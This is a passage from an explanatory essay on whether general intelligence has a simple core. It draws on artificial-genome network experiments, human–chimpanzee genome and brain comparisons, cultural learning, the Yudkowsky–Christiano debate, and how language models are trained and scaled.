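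His confidence comes mostly from having used the hypothesis to explain many other facts about the brain. Others would find this hard to check, and he says he cannot tell how many neuroscientists agree with him. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that the learner is simple. By his definition, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would still learn from scratch. The case for a simple core therefore also depends on the cortex being uniform, and the ferret experiments support that only for two senses.

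### Growing a network from an artificial genome

Zador and three colleagues tested the compressed-instincts reading with a computer experiment in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether a short set of wiring rules could make a network good at a task before any training. A large network performed the task, and a small one, which stood for the genome, generated the large one's weights.

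In the main experiment, the task was to recognize handwritten digits. The large network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the image, then 800 neurons in a middle layer and ten outputs. That made 636,010 parameters. With random weights it got 10% right, as guessing would, and ordinary training raised this to 98%. The experiment began with random weights and worked as follows:

1. **Train the large network.** It practises on 10,000 images, and its weights improve a little.
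2. **Label the neurons.** Each neuron has a label of ten binary digits. For a pixel, five digits give its horizontal position and five its vertical position.
3. **Train the small network to copy.** It receives the labels of two neurons, 20 digits in all, and outputs a single number, the weight of the connection between them. It practises until its outputs are close to the large network's weights. It is too small to memorize them, so it has to find patterns in them.
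4. **Regrow the large network.** The small network generates every weight, and these replace the old ones. The large network then returns to step 1.

After 500 rounds, the researchers tested a newly generated network without any further training. They describe the aim as making this quantity small:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G).

G is the artificial genome, E₀(G) is the error, before training, of the network it generates, and H(G) is the amount of information in the genome. The number γ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller genome. In practice, the researchers fixed the genome's size and reduced the error as far as they could.

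An artificial genome with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the large network, produced a network that got 94% right from the start. With 613 parameters, accuracy was 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to 10%, so the genome had captured where each weight belongs, not just their typical sizes.

The method also worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things such as cats and airplanes. A genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. In BeamRider, a video game about shooting enemy ships, networks played almost as well before any training as trained ones did, even when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

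The researchers also used a simulated cheetah that earns points for moving forward. After ordinary training, it often moved by tumbling or sliding on its back. When its network was grown from a genome about a fifth of the network's size, the cheetah ran normally from the first attempt. Shuvaev and colleagues think compression discouraged the odd solutions.

### How impressive is the compression?

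The 322-fold figure depends on how many more weights the large network had than it needed. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with no middle layer gets 93% of the same digits right with only 7,840 weights. Compared with that network, the artificial genome achieved about a fourfold compression.

Barabási and colleagues used wiring rules that are closer to biology. Their neurons sit on a grid, and each artificial gene is most active at one point and fades with distance, so a neuron's position determines which genes it expresses. A table then gives the strength of connection for each pair of genes. In symbols,

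W = X O Xᵀ,

where X lists the gene activity of each neuron, O is the table, and W contains the resulting weights. (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.) The description stays the same length however many neurons there are. It produced a network that got more than 80% of the digits right with about 4,000-fold compression, or roughly 150 numbers in place of 620,000.

But Barabási and colleagues also tried a non-biological method, which builds the weights by combining random patterns. On the same two-layer network, it did about as well with the same number of adjustable parameters. Much of the compression is therefore possible because handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, whatever the wiring rules. The gap between a human brain's connections and its genome is far larger than the gap in these experiments, and a brain does much harder things.

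Programmers also supplied parts of the design that the artificial genomes' parameter counts leave out. They chose the number of layers, provided the learning algorithm and, for the photographs, provided a network structure suited to images.

The innate ability also didn't reduce the total amount of training. Over 500 rounds, the digit networks saw images five million times, or about 83 passes through the whole collection, while an ordinary network reached 98% after about 20 passes. The learning took place before "birth" instead of after it. This matches Zador's account of evolution on a small scale, but Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge one large difference. In their method, what a network learns during its life changes its genome directly. Real animals can't pass on learned wiring this way, so evolution has to find good genomes more slowly, by selecting among variants.

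### A head start or a better learner?

Zador had suggested that having to fit a brain's design into a small genome might favour rules that carry over to new problems. If so, the same experiments should also have produced better learners. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this in several ways and got mixed results.

On the photographs, the genome gave the generated networks higher starting scores, but they then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. When the researchers took a network grown to recognize digits and trained it on pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues called this disappointing and suggested that both sets of pictures were too simple to require general knowledge about images.

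Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers did work. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the house numbers to learn them, while a network grown from the photograph genome needed one. Copying all the weights of a network trained on photographs worked equally well, but the genome was 92 times smaller than those weights. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with the genome and 4.8 with copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

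The early layers probably detect features useful in any picture, such as edges, while the last layers contain features specific to cats and airplanes. Compression preserved useful features that the old and new tasks shared. It did not create a general ability to learn, and was unlikely to, because the genome encoded only the weights, not the learning algorithm. The experiments show that skills can be compressed into a short description, which makes Zador's reading possible, but they don't show that the human genome uses its space this way.

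### Repeating a module

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) combines an artificial genome with a repeated unit somewhat like Mountcastle's. Its networks received a string of binary digits and had to determine whether the last n digits contained an odd or even number of ones. After 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, the answer is "even" for the last three digits and "odd" for the last four. Larger values of n require more memory.

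The researchers trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons to handle two digits. Then they froze its internal connections, added an identical copy to handle three digits, and kept adding copies. After the first module, they trained only the links between modules and the final outputs. With 80 neurons in each module, every link between two modules has 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights, so a network that handles up to 40 digits has about 243,000 such weights.

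In some networks, the researchers trained these weights directly. In others, a small network generated each weight from the positions of the two neurons and the module's number. Both kinds of network solved equally hard tasks, but the small network had far fewer parameters to train and barely grew as the researchers added modules. The links it generated were very similar from one module to the next, whereas directly trained links had nothing in common. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links also withstood random changes better. Results were similar on a second memory task, in which the networks had to judge whether the latest digit matched an earlier one.

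Copying one unit and linking the copies by a short rule can therefore produce a large working network, as the idea of a uniform cortex requires. But Hamidi and colleagues trained each network for only one kind of memory task, and the modules they copied already contained part of the solution.

### Telling the two readings apart

The instincts of colts, spiders and deer mice are compatible with both views, because a brain with a general learner could also have instincts. Researchers would need to find out where in the brain an innate ability is located, which they could test by silencing a newborn animal's cortex and seeing whether the ability survives. If monkeys that had never seen a face still preferred faces with the cortex silenced, the preference would belong to Byrnes's small set of instincts. If the preference disappeared, and nothing the cortex received before birth could have taught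 it, at least one part of the cortex does not learn from scratch.

Nobody has reported training rewired ferrets to choose between stripes of different tilts, which would show whether they can use their new orientation maps. A harder test of whether the whole cortex uses one learning procedure would be to send visual input to a non-sensory area, such as one used for planning. If that area developed an orientation map and the animal could see with it, the case for a single procedure would be much stronger. If only sensory areas could do this, the cortex would seem to contain at least a few different designs.

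The amount of DNA that makes cortical areas differ could help distinguish the two views. If the areas are versions of one learner with different settings, that DNA should amount to a short list of adjustments. If each area contains its own compressed abilities, there should be a great deal of it, and damage to it should remove particular skills without affecting the ability to learn others. Biologists can't yet read a genome well enough to measure this amount.

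Artificial genomes offer a quicker test, but they can show only what is possible, not what evolution did. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest letting the genome encode rules for learning as well as wiring. Researchers could then give the same large collection of tasks to two genomes of equal size, one encoding only finished weights and the other encoding a way to learn. The genome with finished weights should do better on those tasks at birth. The important comparison would come afterwards, on tasks unlike any in the collection, where a small genome could succeed only if it encoded something general.

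## Chimpanzees and humans: how much changed

People can do many things that none of their distant ancestors ever had to do, such as algebra and spaceflight. Chimpanzees, which along with bonobos are our closest living relatives, can't. Some writers take the small biological difference between the species as evidence that intelligence has a simple core. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The two lines separated recently. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago.
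2. The two species still have very similar DNA.
3. Only one of them does science.

Therefore a small change turned an ape's brain into a general intelligence, and whatever makes intelligence general must be simple.

Even if all three premises are true, they concern only the change. The chimpanzee's brain was already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity,

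K(human) ≤ K(chimpanzee) + K(human | chimpanzee) + c,

where K(human | chimpanzee) is the length of the shortest program that turns the chimpanzee's design into the human one, and c is a small constant. Comparing the two species can tell us about this term, but not about K(chimpanzee). Instructions for turning a car into a taxi fit on a page, but nobody could build a taxi from that page alone.

### Nielsen's estimate

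Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the difference between the species. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, he estimates its size:

- Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs, so the two are about 96% alike.
- At two bits per base pair, that is 250 million bits.
- If half of this concerns the brain, the brain's share is 125 million bits.
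- English text contains about one bit of information per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible.

Nielsen thinks this is too much for one person to understand, but perhaps not for a group of specialists. He chose one half for the sake of argument, since nobody knows the brain's real share. He grants that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in the DNA they share with us. He prefers the view that it lies in the differences because he sympathizes with what he calls "conventional human chauvinism", and he would change his mind if he heard a better argument.

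### Counting the changes that matter

Nielsen's figure of 125 million comes from the first comparison of the two whole genomes, published in 2005 (he gives the date as 2007). Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn (2006), in *What makes us human*, attribute about 35 million of the differing letters to substitutions, in which one letter replaced another, and the other 90 million to insertions and deletions.

Two bits specify a letter but not its position, and editing a chimpanzee genome into a human one requires both. Substitutions are about 86 letters apart on average, so recording the distance from each one to the next takes about 8 bits. Choosing among the three other letters takes another 1.6 bits, which brings the substitutions alone to about 330 million bits. The insertions and deletions come from about five million events. Their positions and lengths, together with the letters that only humans have,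 add roughly 170 million bits. The total is about 500 million bits, twice Nielsen's figure.

The other corrections reduce the total, and by much more. Biologists can't tell from a difference between two species which one changed, so they compare both with a third. If humans have an A where chimpanzees and gorillas have a G, the change probably happened on the human side. The third species has to be a fairly close relative. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn note that the macaque, a monkey, worked much better than the mouse, whose line separated from ours so long ago that later mutations often hide the original letter.

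Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as we have, so about half of the differences arose on their side. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes* (Suntsova and Buzdin, 2020) lists many examples. Nine chromosomes each have a large piece that is reversed in one species relative to the other. Two of these pieces flipped in the human line and seven in the chimpanzee line. Humans have lost 510 stretches of DNA that chimpanzees and other primates kept, and chimpanzees have lost more than 300 others.

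Most changes on the human side also have no noticeable effect. Selection protects only about 8% of human DNA, and it removes many of the mutations that occur there. So at most about 1.4 million of the roughly 17.5 million human substitutions should lie in protected DNA.

Even fewer of the changes were improvements. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn cite a comparison of humans and macaques that found up to one favourable change to a protein every 200 years. At that rate, the human line would have gained about 30,000 such changes in six million years.

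| What the list includes | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Nielsen's count, without positions | 250 million bits |
| The same differences, with positions | 500 million bits |
| Changes on the human side only | 270 million bits |
| Human substitutions in protected DNA | at most 20 million bits |
| Favourable changes to human proteins | 0.6 million bits |

The last figure, about 74 kilobytes, is too small in one respect, because it leaves out changes to the DNA that controls when and where genes are active. Many biologists expect these changes to matter more than changes to proteins, since the average protein differs between the two species by only two amino acids. The figure is too large in another respect, because it covers the whole body and not only the brain. The genes with the clearest signs of recent selection affect traits such as smell, immunity and sperm production.

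A change with a short description can also have a large effect. Suntsova and Buzdin describe the gene SRGAP2, which limits how many small spines grow on a neuron. Neurons receive most of their signals through these spines. The human line acquired extra, incomplete copies of this gene. One of them makes a protein that blocks the original, and experiments on mouse embryos suggest that this makes neurons grow more spines and take longer to mature. An instruction to copy a stretch of DNA, leave off the end and insert the copy somewhere else takes fewer than 100 bits. The change can affect neurons throughout the cortex because the cells already contain everything needed to carry it out.

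### What the complete genomes added

The 2005 comparison left out long stretches of repetitive DNA that the technology of the time could not piece together. Yoo and colleagues filled most of these gaps for six species of ape and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome does not line up one-to-one with another's. This range covers all the apes, not just humans and chimpanzees. Even 12.5% would be about 390 million letters, or 780 million bits by Nielsen's method, three times his total.

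*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* does not show that humans and chimpanzees are three times as different as Nielsen thought. According to its supplementary notes, a letter counts as unaligned whenever the software finds no partner for it in the other genome. The cause may be a real gain or loss of DNA, but it may also be missing data or a failure of the software, which often has trouble with repeats. The notes also compare the two copies of the genome that a single gorilla inherited, one from each parent. Outside the sex chromosomes, 13.8% of the DNA did not align, though both copies came from healthy members of the same species.

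Repeated DNA also contains much less information than its length suggests. In gorillas, copies of one unit of about 36 letters fill 3.8 million letters of DNA, while in chimpanzees they fill only 56,000. Storing the gorilla's copies letter by letter, at two bits each, would take 7.6 million bits. An instruction to write the unit about 105,000 times takes around 90 bits, plus corrections wherever the copies differ.

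In the newly readable DNA, Yoo and colleagues found genes unique to humans, including the incomplete copy of SRGAP2, that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Biologists therefore have good reason to search these regions, but the total amount of unaligned DNA is a poor measure of how much the brain's design changed.

### The fastest-changing regions

Looking for places where the human line changed unusually fast gives a shorter list. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, compared twenty complete genomes from humans and other apes. They looked for 500-letter stretches with at least 29 changes between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and the common ancestor of the people in their sample. A typical stretch has about three. They found 1,596 of these fast-changing regions, which cover 1.7 million letters,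 or 0.05% of the genome.

At two bits per letter, all of these regions would fit into 425 kilobytes. The changes that make us human could take up more space than this, because the search could find only clusters of changes. It would miss a single altered letter elsewhere, even though one such change can switch a gene on in a new place.

These regions do not set a lower limit either, because many of them may have nothing to do with being human. They tend to lie in DNA that mutates easily, and Luo and colleagues expect that some changed only for that reason and by chance. As a group they show signs of ancient natural selection, but chimpanzees have even more such regions, 2,517 by the same method. The count also depends on which genomes are compared. Two earlier searches by some of the same researchers found 1,581 and 3,268 human regions, partly because they counted DNA letters that vary from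 person to person. The new search includes people of European, Ashkenazi and Han Chinese ancestry but nobody of recent African ancestry, so it may still count some of this variation.

Luo and colleagues tested seven of the regions in mouse embryos, and all seven increased the activity of a test gene in the brain. They had picked regions that already looked active in developing brains, so a smaller share of the other 1,589 would probably do the same. Several regions also worked in human heart cells. A list of fast-changing regions is a good place to look for the genes behind human thought, but nobody yet knows which of them contributed to it.

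### More neurons on the same plan

The most visible difference between the two brains is size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count a brain's neurons by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In 2009, she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cortex. That is about the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so she calculated that a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay roughly the same size in larger brains. By this primate pattern, a chimpanzee should have about 28 billion neurons, a third as many as a person.

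If the number of neurons explains the gap, the genetic change could have been tiny. The cells that produce neurons double with each round of division, so fewer than two extra rounds would triple their number. In 2020, researchers in Germany and Japan gave marmoset fetuses a human gene called ARHGAP11B, which chimpanzees lack. The fetuses grew a larger, more folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the animals would have been more intelligent.

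This explanation supports the simple-core hypothesis, since it implies that a single design can go from cracking nuts to doing physics just by getting bigger. But comparisons with other animals show that having more neurons isn't enough on its own. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though only 5.6 billion are in its cortex. Another research group, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human. Among people, the correlation between brain size and intelligence test scores is only about 0.3, so brain size accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that link.

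Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. He points out that strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. If a brain four times as large had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a roughly chimpanzee-sized brain, into a modern human, the change would probably have taken much less time.

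Yudkowsky also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let a smaller brain do the same work, and more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favor the smaller brain, leaving more energy for other things, such as the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew. He infers that better ways of thinking made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as people may spend more on lighting when it gets cheaper because they use so much more of it.

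The brain's need for food may explain the delay, even if its methods didn't improve. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain use about 500. She and a colleague calculated that an ape with a human's body and brain would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating raw food. Cooking makes more of the energy in food available, so it may have removed this limit. If so, a larger brain could have been useful for millions of years before our ancestors could feed one. Researchers disagree about when people began to cook. Yudkowsky may still be right that the brain's methods improved too, but the time evolution took is weak evidence for that.

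### Culture

Another possible reason chimpanzees lack science is that they lack a culture that accumulates knowledge. No single person could invent a smartphone from nothing. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people do well mainly because they learn from one another, and that a person without this shared knowledge is fairly helpless.

One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which was stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave the explorers cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began making their own. They apparently skipped preparation steps that make the plant safe to live on, and they wasted away despite eating large amounts. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had ordinary human brains and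 a strong reason to think hard, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

A little arithmetic shows how a small improvement in copying could lead to a large difference in technology. Suppose that a group invents one new technique per generation, and that each technique it already has survives into the next generation with probability q. The number of techniques then settles at

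1 / (1 − q).

With q at 50%, the group never has more than about two techniques. With q at 90% it has ten, and with q at 99% it has a hundred. The members of the third group copy each other more reliably than those of the first, but they are no more inventive.

Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, too young to have learned much from their culture. Some tasks involved the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching.

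| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

In one of the social tasks, an adult showed how to pop open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children copied the adult, but the apes mostly ignored the demonstration and tried to smash the tube or pull out the contents with their teeth.

These results are what Henrich's explanation predicts, because the children were ahead only in the skills that make culture possible. But critics pointed out that the testers were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to learn from another species. The children were also much younger than many of the apes, and children's physical skills keep improving for years. The experiment therefore supports an early human advantage in social learning more strongly than it rules out other advantages.

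Raising an ape in a human culture isn't enough to give it human intelligence. In the 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua never learned to speak, though the boy began to imitate her food calls. Human and chimpanzee brains must differ in some way that matters for learning from others, even if the difference is small.

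Yudkowsky treats culture as a serious alternative to his own explanation. He notes that the more we credit writing and large populations for the moon landing, the less we can credit the individual brain. But he also presents the natural reply that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would still never understand linear algebra. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed an important threshold when knowledge began to accumulate, but he doubts that all the gains from crossing it are behind us, since the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did.

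If culture explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the human addition to the ape's brain might be little more than a strong tendency to copy others and pay attention to what they mean. Such a learner could be simple to describe, but most of its abilities would come from knowledge that billions of people had built up over thousands of generations. Somebody building a machine would have to supply that knowledge or find another way to produce it.

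### What the common ancestor could already do

The equal scores on the physical tasks also suggest that much of our intelligence is older than our species. Apes remember where things are, compare quantities, use tools and learn from their mistakes. A bonobo called Kanzi learned to understand a good deal of spoken English. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported in 1993 that he responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them new to him, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. The girl soon went far beyond this, while the messages Kanzi gave by pointing to symbols stayed short.

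Since both species have these abilities, the simplest assumption is that their common ancestor had them too. A list of genetic differences between the species doesn't include them. The learning procedure that the simple-core hypothesis predicts could be among them, in which case Nielsen's 125 million bits leave out the most important part.

Yudkowsky's account of evolution also suggests that most of the brain's complicated machinery is older than the split. A new mutation that gives its carriers an advantage s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about

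2 ln(N) / s

generations, where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a mutation raises the average number of surviving children by 1% in a population of 10,000. It then has a 2% chance of spreading, and takes about 1,840 generations to do so.

Many useful mutations can spread at the same time, but a part that works only in combination with an earlier part can't spread until the earlier one is common. At 25 years per generation, six million years contain about 240,000 generations, enough for only about 130 such steps strictly one after another. The figure is rough because stronger advantages spread faster and a second mutation can begin to spread before the first has reached everyone. Yudkowsky uses this kind of reasoning to explain why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with some adjustments, instead of a new organ.

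This reasoning supports the claim that what humans added has no deep structure of its own, but it does not change how old or large the machinery underneath is. A defender of the simple core can answer that this older machinery may also be mostly one learning procedure, which humans have more of. That could be true, but comparing the two species cannot test it because both have the older machinery. The evidence has to come from studying brains, as in the experiments on rewired ferrets.

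The chimpanzee may also be a misleading stand-in for the common ancestor. Its line could have lost some mental abilities in the past six million years, in which case the human line gained less than the difference between living chimpanzees and humans. A large loss seems unlikely because fossils show that early members of the human line had brains about as large as a chimpanzee's, though skulls preserve little about how a brain worked.

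### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a different lesson from the comparison in a 2018 essay, arguing that chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection never favoured those that were good at it. The skills a chimpanzee needs to survive overlap only a little with those needed to make tools, do science or build up a culture, so he thinks it quite possible that a few simple alterations would greatly improve a chimpanzee's abilities in all three. Richard Ngo quotes the main passage in a later post, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

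If a farmer has bred cattle only for pulling ploughs and then starts breeding them for milk, the yield may rise quickly because nobody had tried to increase it before. That rise wouldn't show that cows have a simple core of milk production. Similarly, a sudden improvement in technology might show only that selection had not previously favoured the abilities behind it.

Selection would have done little to favour culture in particular, because an animal that is slightly better at copying gains little if its neighbours know nothing worth copying. A comment under another of Ngo's posts, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, restates Christiano's argument that evolution keeps only what improves fitness in the short run, which culture at first does not, whereas people building AI can choose designs for their usefulness. Christiano therefore expects AI to improve more steadily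 than our ancestors did, with no sudden jump like the one from apes to humans.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, but denied that this explains away the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. He argued that humans were not selected for building nuclear plants either. They were selected for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also handle chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. "Natural selection moves by adding genes, and not too many of them," he wrote. Since so many new fields opened up at once, he inferred that some fairly small addition to an ape's brain must make it useful for all of them.

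This is a strong reply to the comparison with cattle. Breeders get more milk by selecting for it, but humans can do nuclear physics even though our ancestors were never selected for that ability. Something about the human brain must carry over to problems unlike those it evolved to solve. It could be better abstract reasoning, as Yudkowsky thinks, or language and copying, which let people build up methods for new problems over many generations. Either would be general and might have taken only a modest genetic change.

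Yudkowsky also uses the comparison to argue that intelligence did not get harder to improve as it increased. If each improvement had been much harder to evolve than the last, he expects that other species would have had time to catch up. Many species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of all the rest, but only one has built a civilization. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since our species may have no close competitors today partly because they died out, perhaps with our help. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, lived until roughly 40,000 years ago, and other human relatives survived about as long. A single history also cannot show how often a small change to an ape would lead to science, because the question can only be asked where some species has already made that leap.

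## Large language models: short programs, large learned networks

Engineers can train a language model as many times as their budget allows, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution. They can also measure the program, the data and the finished network separately.

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are built on these networks.

### Predicting the next word

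Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, s, for how well it would fit next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

If the network gave probability p to the token that actually came next in the text, its loss is −ln p. Solomonoff's theory uses the same penalty for bad forecasts, apart from the unit.

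Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text reads "the cat sat on the sofa". The network has just read "the".

| Word | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1 | 58% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 46% |
| sofa | 0 | 21% | −0.79 | 0.39 | 34% |
| moon | 0 | 21% | 0.21 | −0.11 | 20% |

A score's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that score increases. With this loss, it equals the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the right one. The procedure subtracts half of its gradient from each score, which lowers the loss from 1.55 to 1.09. Real training uses much smaller steps.

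In this example the scores are themselves the parameters. A real network calculates its scores from the parameters through a long chain of additions and multiplications. Backpropagation works back along that chain to find how each parameter affects the loss. In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy demonstrates it with L = ab + a, where a = 2 and b = 3. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, because a appears in both terms, while raising b by 0.001 raises L by 0.002. The gradients are therefore 4 and 2. The same method works for billions of parameters.

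Nearly all large language models use some form of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It alternates two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each position in the text produces three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares its query with the keys of the positions up to and including its own, and takes a weighted average of their values:

weights = softmax(q·k_1/√d, q·k_2/√d, …), output = weight_1 × v_1 + weight_2 × v_2 + …

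Here d is the length of the lists. In Karpathy's example, the network has processed "emm" and predicts the next letter of "emma". The query at the second m might match the key of the e, a recent vowel, so information about the e flows to that position. The other kind of layer processes each position separately.

### Learning from feedback

A network trained only this way continues documents, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further, first on example conversations, with the same loss, and then on its own answers. A person, another model or a checking program scores these answers, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

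In a common version of this last stage, the model attempts the same problem several times. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The procedure then raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers with a strength of 0.75, and lowers it in the six wrong ones with a strength of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For much the same reason, AlphaProof favoured statements that its network solved only some of the time.

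### Two hundred lines and 758 gigabytes

Karpathy wanted to find out how short the whole procedure could be. His program is a single 200-line file of plain Python, about 10 kilobytes, containing backpropagation, a small transformer, the training loop and the code for generating text. A note at the top of the file reads, "Everything else is just efficiency." *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes him on cutting the program down from 243 lines.

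The program learns from a list of 32,033 first names and then makes up new ones, such as "karai" and "vialan". Its loss starts at about 3.3, the value for guessing at random among 27 tokens, and falls to about 2.37 after a minute on a laptop. In an earlier lecture, Karpathy reached about 2.45 on the same names with a table of how often each letter follows another, so at this size the network is only slightly better than counting.

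*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six models whose makers published the code, data, training logs and weights. The largest has 379 billion parameters. In most of its layers, a small router picks 8 of 192 blocks to process each token, so each token uses only about 24 billion parameters.

| | Karpathy's program | *K2-Horizon* flagship |
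|---|---|---|
| Code | 200 lines | 17 repositories for the whole family |
| Parameters | 4,192 | 379 billion |
| Size of the weights | 34 kilobytes | 758 gigabytes |
| Tokens read in training | about 7,000 | about 17 trillion |
| Operations | about 2 × 10^8 | about 2 × 10^24 |

The last row uses a rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradients. It excludes the later training on feedback.

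The flagship's weights take up about 76 million times as much space as Karpathy's program, and a thousand times the human genome's capacity. Other models are larger still. Kimi says its open model K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Karpathy says that commercial systems have better ways of splitting text, larger networks and parallel chips, among other things, but that none of these differences from his program change the core algorithm. That is largely right, but the algorithm is only useful if it runs efficiently. At the speed his program runs on a laptop, training the flagship would take about 25 billion years, nearly twice the age of the universe.

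### Where the information comes from

Karpathy's program begins by setting its random seed to 42, which fixes all its later random choices. Anyone who runs it on the same names with the same version of Python should get the same 4,192 parameters. Those parameters take up 34 kilobytes, while the program and the thousand names it actually uses take up about 17, or about half as much.

The general rule is

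K(W | D) ≤ length of the code + length of the seed + c,

where W stands for the weights, D for the training data in the order the program reads them, and K(W | D) for the length of the shortest program that prints W when it can consult D. The code and the seed are tiny next to 758 gigabytes. Almost all the information in a large network's weights must therefore have come from its data.

Someone without the training data would do better to copy the flagship's weights, because the data its makers released for the model family takes up 21.6 terabytes, 28 times the size of those weights.

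Several teams now publish everything that such a reconstruction needs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another family of models for which outsiders can retrace every training stage from released code and data. Reproducing a model exactly is harder. During the flagship's training, the loss sometimes jumped, and the system or its engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. At one point, training restarted ten times from the same checkpoint. Six of the attempts reached step 199,538, and the same jump occurred in five of them but not in the sixth. The results probably differed because parallel chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding.

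Human decisions add very little to the description. *K2-Horizon* counts 40 occasions when the run went back further than the latest checkpoint. Recording where all 40 started and ended would take about 1,500 bits. Recording the rounding would take far more, but a second run with different rounding should produce an equally good network, so those bits add nothing to the network's abilities.

About ten trillion of the flagship's tokens were synthetic, meaning that software, mostly other models, had written or rewritten them. By Kolmogorov's measure, such text contains little information beyond the programs that produced it and the human writing they learned from. It can still help a learner with limited computing power, for example by spelling out reasoning steps that the original writers skipped. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure this kind of structure.

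### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls along smooth curves as the models, the data and the computation grow. The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the second term 0.08 and the third 0.16, for a total of about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters would cut the second term by a little more than half, and ten times as much text would cut the third by a little less than half. In 2024 other researchers showed that the DeepMind team had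 fitted the constants badly, but these researchers kept the form of the formula.

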